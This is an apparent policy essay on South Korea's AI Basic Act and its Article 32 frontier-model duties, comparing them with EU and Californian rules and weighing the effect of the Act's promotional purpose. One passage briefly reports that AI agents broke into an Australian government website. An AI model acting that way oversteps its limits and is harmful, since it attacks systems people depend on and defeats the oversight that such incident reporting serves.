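The EU's rules are more demanding on the worst dangers. The Code lists loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks a developer must consider. Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean Act names neither danger. A developer that had tested thoroughly for the EU would therefore learn little more by complying with Article 32.

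Researchers disagree about whether rules in one place improve a model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model worldwide but give Europe detailed documents and everyone else minimal ones. Another researcher argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If so, Korean users would already benefit from the EU's rules without Article 32.

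Both arguments suggest that a developer of this kind would mostly give Korea copies of work it did for other jurisdictions. If the developer uses the same safety measures wherever it releases the model, EU rules have already prompted most of that work. If only the paperwork differs between jurisdictions, Korea's small fine is unlikely to make a company change its model.

The clearest exception is incident reporting. SB 53 lets California officials share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. MSIT therefore could not count on hearing from California about a failure that also affected people in Korea.

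In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that AI agents had broken into a government website, 김 reports. The government judged that it had received too little information. It now plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports by law, and to create a regulator for frontier developers. A Korean duty to report within 24 hours could give MSIT time to warn hospitals or government offices that use the same model.

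Article 32 could also lead to new safety work at developers that other laws barely cover, such as the laboratory with little revenue or a Korean company that sells only at home. It would keep some safety duties in place if the US Congress overrode the state laws. These benefits are mostly potential for now, because the reporting rule is still a draft and known Korean models are well below the threshold.

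MSIT could reduce the duplication without losing much by accepting the EU and Californian documents as they are and requiring a short supplement on risks specific to Korea, such as whether safeguards work as well in Korean as in English. New Korean test results from an American developer would be more useful than translations of its existing documents. SB 53 takes a similar approach to incident reporting, allowing California to accept compliance with a federal standard that is roughly as strict as its own or stricter.

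### How common are binding duties in countries like Korea?

The best available count comes from Schwab and colleagues' survey of the EU and nineteen countries, including Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Brazil. They call these twenty "middle powers", meaning places that host no frontier developer but influence how others use and regulate AI.

Five researchers searched laws, regulations, guidance and strategies between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They worked from the original texts instead of summaries, used an eight-step test to decide whether each document was relevant, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, as well as where they had searched thoroughly and found nothing.

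A review of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents, of which only 20 were binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing serious risks from general-purpose AI, but only the EU and Korea had binding duties in force that applied to AI providers across the whole economy. France and Germany come under the EU's rules, so Korea is the only one of the seventeen jurisdictions outside the EU with such a duty.

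Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would impose mandatory duties, but none has passed. The United Kingdom has a well-developed institute for testing frontier models, but the institute has no legal mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The survey contradicts itself on evaluation. Its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. The summary looks right, because Article 30 mainly supports companies that want testing or certification. Article 32 requires developers to assess risks, which will usually involve some testing, but it does not specify any tests.

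Binding duties to report incidents are rarer still. The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. Nine apply to AI providers, and only three of those nine are binding and in force, all from the EU. The only Korean entry was voluntary guidance for financial companies, because the Draft Notice was still out for consultation.

These figures have several limitations. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not hold for other countries. They also based their categories partly on the EU's Act, and this favours the EU in the comparison. None of them read Korean well enough to work without AI-assisted translation, although an outside expert checked the Korean results. Finally, they counted what laws require, not whether companies comply.

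The survey discusses a more basic objection from the researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers cannot realistically constrain frontier developers through their own laws and should govern how people use AI instead. Leading American developers have been slow to name representatives in Korea, which partly supports his view. But requiring a company to report an incident that hurts people in Korea is much less ambitious than trying to control how it trains its models in California. Korea will be the first country in the survey outside the EU to require frontier developers to report such incidents if MSIT finalises the Draft Notice in its present form before any of the others act.

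## Has the promotional purpose protected the frontier duties or weakened them?

South Korea has a binding safety duty that most comparable countries lack, but the fine backing it is too small to matter to any frontier developer. The AI Basic Act's promotional purpose could help explain the duty, the small fine, both, or neither.

### Three explanations

On the *protection* view, the law won broad support because it was sold mainly as industrial policy, and lawmakers who wanted subsidies and data centres accepted Article 32, a duty they might not have passed by itself. The government can now tighten that duty by decree. On the *weakening* view, the same purpose gave officials a reason to keep every duty light and to put the industry's own ministry in charge. On the *little effect* view, the results have other causes, such as foreign models, trade with the United States, the lack of a Korean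 developer near the threshold, or the Korean habit of leaving details to decrees.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Little dispute over Article 32, and later rules that build on it | Promotional bills that fail, or similar duties that pass easily without promotion |
| Weakening | Officials cite the needs of industry when they soften duties, and the duties are milder than elsewhere | Equally mild duties in laws with other purposes |
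| Little effect | The duties follow foreign rules, trade or legal custom | Similar countries with different purposes getting very different duties |

Protection and weakening can both be true. Promotion might have helped Article 32 through the National Assembly and then kept it mild.

### An earlier bill without the duty

The best test is an earlier Korean AI bill that also put industry first, which a subcommittee of the previous Assembly approved on 14 February 2023. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report by two digital-rights groups, say the bill adopted the principle "permit first, regulate later" and put no responsibilities on companies. That seems too harsh, since according to Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, the bill required companies to tell users about AI in listed high-risk fields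 and to take measures to make that AI safe. But neither account mentions a duty that depended on training compute.

The 2023 bill expired in May 2024. In the next Assembly, Jeong Jeom-sik introduced the bill that contained the core of Article 32. Chang and colleagues describe it as effectively the government's own proposal and say every member of the ruling party signed it. They found that it dropped "permit first, regulate later" but otherwise differed little from the 2023 bill. If both accounts are right, the government's side added the compute-based duty to a bill that was still mainly promotional.

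Promotion can't explain this change, because it was the aim of both bills. Foreign events are a better explanation. President Biden's order on frontier models came in October 2023, between the two bills. In May 2024, South Korea co-hosted an AI summit at which companies including Samsung and Naver promised to manage the severe risks of their most advanced models. 양 concludes from the Assembly's minutes that Biden's order influenced the Act a good deal, though 양's example is the definition of generative AI rather than a frontier duty. Jie reports that in January 2026 the deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man said MSIT was starting "from the most basic level of global consensus". This evidence supports the view that the promotional purpose had little effect, at least on where the duty came from.

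The 2023 bill is also some evidence against the view that the promotional purpose protected the frontier duties. It was more promotional than the Act, and it failed even though MSIT pressed for it and cited the coming summit. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission had attacked the principle of "permit first, regulate later". MSIT removed the principle but, according to Chang and colleagues, told companies in closed meetings that it had only "minimally incorporated" its critics' views. Calling a bill industrial policy was therefore not enough to pass it, though this bill may have failed for unrelated reasons, since many bills expire at the end of an Assembly's term.

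### Did promotion win the votes?

The Act itself had much wider support. 양 sorts its source bills into some that mainly promoted industry, some that mainly protected basic rights, and several that did both, including Jeong's. The committee's version was a compromise between them. The lawmaker Lee Hae-min told colleagues that the bills were "fighting" over the European and American models and that the Act needed a balance. Members also discussed whether the title should refer to developing the AI industry or just AI, and they left "industry" out.

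Businesses had reasons to accept the package. The Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, reports in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025) that companies expected clearer rules and more government support. Their main worry was that the high-impact category was vague and might cover too much.

Lawmakers have also defended the Act by saying that 80–90% of it promotes industry, according to Lee. This is only true on a generous count. The amended Act has 46 articles. Six put duties on companies, and two more cover investigations and fines, which leaves

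38 ÷ 46 ≈ 83%.

But the 38 include definitions, statistics and ethical principles. The industry chapter has 17 articles, or 37% of the total, and adding the chapter on national plans and institutions raises the share to 52%. The boast still shows that lawmakers thought promotion was the more popular part.

Article 32 seems to have caused little argument. 양 draws five disputes from the minutes, including those over the digital divide and the exemption for national defence, and Article 32 isn't among them. 양 was writing about social security, so the list may leave out other disputes. But Chang and colleagues don't criticise Article 32 either, although they complain that the Act lacks other duties for general-purpose AI.

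Lawmakers may have let Article 32 pass in silence because they wanted the rest of the Act, or because it would cost no Korean company anything. The duties on labelling and high-impact AI are a better test, because they affected many Korean firms and caused far more dispute. They also passed, which gives some support to the view that the Act's promotional purpose protected its duties.

Bans on particular uses of AI did not pass. According to Chang and colleagues, the government opposed them partly because they could hinder industrial development. The promotional purpose thus seems to have blocked bans but allowed duties that companies could meet while still selling their products. Article 32 fits this pattern, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that under the Act, systems "remain deployable when the applicable duties are met".

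Not every change in the Assembly favoured companies. Chang and colleagues list several improvements on the ruling party's bill, including MSIT's power to investigate and issue corrective orders, and a right for affected people to file complaints. Without these changes, MSIT would have had even less power to enforce Article 32. They probably owe more to bargaining with the opposition, which had sponsored twelve of the nineteen bills, than to the promotional purpose.

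### Did Article 32 fare worse than the Act's other duties?

All the duties on companies come under the same purpose clause, so comparing them holds the country, the ministry and the official aim constant.

| | Notice and labelling (Article 31) | Frontier AI (Article 32) | High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in January 2026 | Ordinary generative AI services | No existing model, in the government's view | No domestic service, in the government's view |
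| How the rules limit the burden | Invisible labels allowed for much content | Two conditions besides compute | Similar measures under other laws count |
| Fine without an order first | Yes, for not telling users | No | No |
| What the public sees | The notices and labels | Nothing | Main points of the company's risk management |
| Bills of June to August 2026 | Two would relax or divide the duty | One would add state control of dangerous models | One would cover more uses at work |

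Article 32 did about as badly on coverage and fines as the high-impact duties, and worse than the duty to notify users. It did better than the labelling duty in that lawmakers have not tried to loosen it. That could change once a Korean company has to comply.

The labelling duty affects ordinary firms, and MSIT responded by trying to lighten it without abandoning it. Its Guidelines let companies mark much AI-generated content with data that only a machine can read, but companies that do this must also tell users at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content. According to 조벼리, companies complain that this second step makes the option almost useless.

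The promotional purpose applies to both the frontier and the high-impact duties, so it cannot by itself explain why they differ. The most striking difference is in publication. If promotion were the reason for keeping Article 32 submissions secret, one would expect MSIT to first exempt the smaller Korean companies with high-impact AI from publication. Security is a more plausible reason, since a full account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, but that would justify redacting the submissions rather than keeping them entirely secret.

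The promotional purpose could explain features the duties share, such as the low maximum fine and the grace period. A professor at Hanyang University told DIGITIMES that none of the Act's three main criteria (field of use, amount of compute and generative function) was very strict on its own. Comparing these mild duties with one another therefore can't show whether all of them would have been stronger in a different kind of law.

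### Was the Act designed to have "no bite"?

Min makes the strongest case that the promotional purpose weakened the frontier duties, arguing that MSIT put promotion so far ahead that the Act's regulatory functions became "largely symbolic". Besides the delayed fines and high threshold, Min cites the government's renaming of the National AI Committee to the National AI *Strategy* Committee as a shift from oversight to growth. Min also criticises MSIT for not using its power to add new fields to the high-impact list.

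Korean civil society largely agrees. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation in the draft Decree "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness. 양 agrees in milder terms, writing that the Act's support for industry is specific, but its protection of basic rights is too abstract and it has no effective way to stop a rights-violating system in advance.

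The committee's name is weak evidence. According to ITIF, the committee's job under the original Act already included approving the national AI plan and deciding on research and investment. MSIT, which kept its name, enforces Article 32.

Article 32 uses the same compute threshold as California and New York, and Korea, like both states and the EU, does not require developers to get a new frontier model approved before release. Because these features are common, they are weak evidence that the promotional purpose weakened the duties. Any weakening is more likely to be found where Korea differs from all three, such as in its tiny fine, its secret risk assessments and its grace period with no fixed end.

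The best evidence that the promotional purpose weakened the rules is what officials have said. They promised the minimum necessary regulation, defended the pause in investigations as relief for start-ups, and opposed bans for the sake of industry. These priorities probably had some effect on the rules. But the evidence is much stronger for the Act as a whole than for Article 32, which seems to have been included in relief that MSIT designed mainly for smaller companies.

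MSIT's best reply is that it intended the duties to be light. Kim told reporters, "The goal is not to stop AI development through regulation," and said the ministry wanted people to be able to use AI with a sense of trust. That is a reasonable defence of modest duties but a poor one for not checking whether companies meet them, since people have little reason to trust a safety assessment that nobody outside the company has examined.

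### Are Korean laws usually this mild?

The small maximum fine in the AI Basic Act is some evidence of the Act's promotional purpose, because Korean regulators do not always fine companies lightly. In August 2025, the privacy regulator fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data breach, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

This is evidence against the idea that legal custom explains the fine, and it gives Min a good argument. The privacy regulator's main job is to protect personal data, while MSIT must also build an industry.

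But the privacy law was not always so strict. The Assembly passed it in 2011, turned the regulator into a stronger central agency in 2020, and only in 2023 allowed fines of up to 3% of a company's total turnover. Supporters of the protection view could say that the AI Basic Act is at the start of the same path. They may be right, but twelve years is a very long time in AI. Large leaks of personal data also gave lawmakers a reason to strengthen the privacy law, and they would surely rather not see frontier AI cause serious harm before they act.

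### What can other countries show?

Japan's law also promotes AI but puts no comparable duty on frontier developers, so promotion alone does not produce such a duty. The comparison also weakens one version of the view that the promotional purpose had little effect, which holds that the lack of a domestic frontier developer determined the outcome. If it had, Japan and Korea should have ended up with similar laws.

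Timing may partly explain the difference. Korea's Assembly passed its Act while Biden's order was still in force. Japan passed its law in May 2025, after President Trump revoked the order and while the American government firmly opposed new rules. If Korea's bill had taken six months longer, Article 32 might have looked quite different. This is speculation, but it fits the earlier evidence that the duty came from abroad.

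The best argument that the promotional purpose protected the frontier duties is probably that a Korean lawmaker who wanted to vote against Article 32 would also have had to vote against help for start-ups. Opponents of a bill that is only about safety can vote against it without rejecting anything else. The laws in California and New York, with their published safety frameworks and larger fines, seem to show that narrow safety laws are firmer, but such laws can also be blocked or weakened. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier safety bill that both houses had passed, and New York cut its penalties sharply after passing its law.

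Among the American laws, SB 53 also has a promotional part, which began work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. 양 notes that the EU law's stated aims include innovation as well as health, safety and basic rights. The EU law is also very broad, with 113 articles, and has by far the largest fines of the group, which shows that a law can be strict even when it is broad and partly promotional.

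In the widest comparison, Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, and that almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings. By outside estimates, no developer in any of the twenty, including Korea, had trained a model above 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. A government in this position has to regulate models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax", in the survey's words. Weak rules are therefore common in countries with all kinds of AI laws, which is good evidence that Korea's promotional purpose isn't the only cause of its weak enforcement.

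These comparisons are seriously limited because Korea differs from California in its legal system, its industry, its dependence on American technology and much else besides the purpose of its law. With one Korean Act and a handful of foreign ones, there are more possible causes than cases. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Korea had tried to pass a separate frontier safety law in 2024. The 2023 bill is the closest substitute because so much else was the same, but it is also a single case.

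### Has the legal base been useful?

If the promotional purpose has protected the frontier duties, Article 32 should also be easy to build on. The government could lower the compute threshold by decree. 양 thinks that because the law is so new, adding missing protections to decrees and guidelines is more realistic than amending the Act. In the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, the lawyer Alex Roberts sees an effort to "align regulatory credibility with economic ambition".

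A decree can loosen the duty just as easily, without a vote in the Assembly. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would probably exclude Grok 4.

So far, the government and the Assembly have mostly built on the promotional half of the Act. The one substantial amendment supports the adoption of AI, and 이데일리 reported in July that the Assembly was still working on more laws to promote the industry (*AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). The main sign of tighter safety duties is the stricter 24-hour deadline for incident reports, which is not yet binding. Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models would go much further, but it had only just reached the Assembly when 안 wrote about it in August.

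Ha Jung-woo's plan to organise all ministries' AI legislation around the Act gives lawmakers an obvious place to put stronger frontier rules. But it could let a ministry reject a separate safety law by arguing that Article 32 already covers the subject.

ITIF fears that clumsy regulation will weaken the Act's support for industry. In its view, putting regulation and industry support in one law means that South Korea cannot keep the good parts "without also locking in what does not" work. The December 2025 amendment suggests otherwise, because the Assembly changed the promotional provisions and left Article 32 alone. But the amendment also weakens the argument that the promotional provisions protect Article 32. If lawmakers can amend the two separately, the popularity of the promotional provisions protected Article 32 when the Assembly passed the Act but may not protect it from a later amendment.

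### Survival on paper and effects on conduct

Most of the evidence that the promotional purpose protected the frontier duties concerns whether Article 32 exists. The article passed, took effect on time, and faces no known repeal bill. None of this shows that a developer has run an extra test or delayed a risky release because of the article.

The argument that the promotional purpose has weakened the frontier duties is mainly about conduct, on which the evidence is also thin. Min's prediction is plausible, but it has not really been tested in the first year, because no model was officially in scope in January 2026 and any submissions are secret.

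For a large American developer that already complies with the EU's and California's rules, the view that the promotional purpose has had little effect is probably closest to the truth, except on reporting incidents that affect Koreans.

Without Article 32, a Korean developer that sells only in Korea might not have to explain its model's dangers to anyone. If MSIT also supplied the developer's GPUs, the promotional purpose could strengthen the Article 32 duty or make it nearly worthless, depending on whether the ministry was willing to withhold GPUs from a careless team.

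Some people in the industry argue that companies should treat safety and trust as an advantage abroad instead of just a regulatory burden. 정현정 (2026), in *한국, AI '모럴 리더십'잡아야*, reports this argument from a panel on how South Korea could stand out in the world AI market, which included an MSIT official and an Upstage executive. It is the most hopeful version of the view that promotion protects the frontier duties, because it gives developers a commercial reason to do more than the law requires.

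The duties would work much better if customers could see the results. A bank in Jakarta choosing between a Korean model and a Chinese one cannot read what the Korean developer sent to MSIT. The developer could publish its own account, but the bank would not know whether MSIT had received the same one. MSIT could fix this by publishing a short summary of each submission, with security details removed. The summaries would help honest Korean developers sell their models and let outsiders check careless developers.
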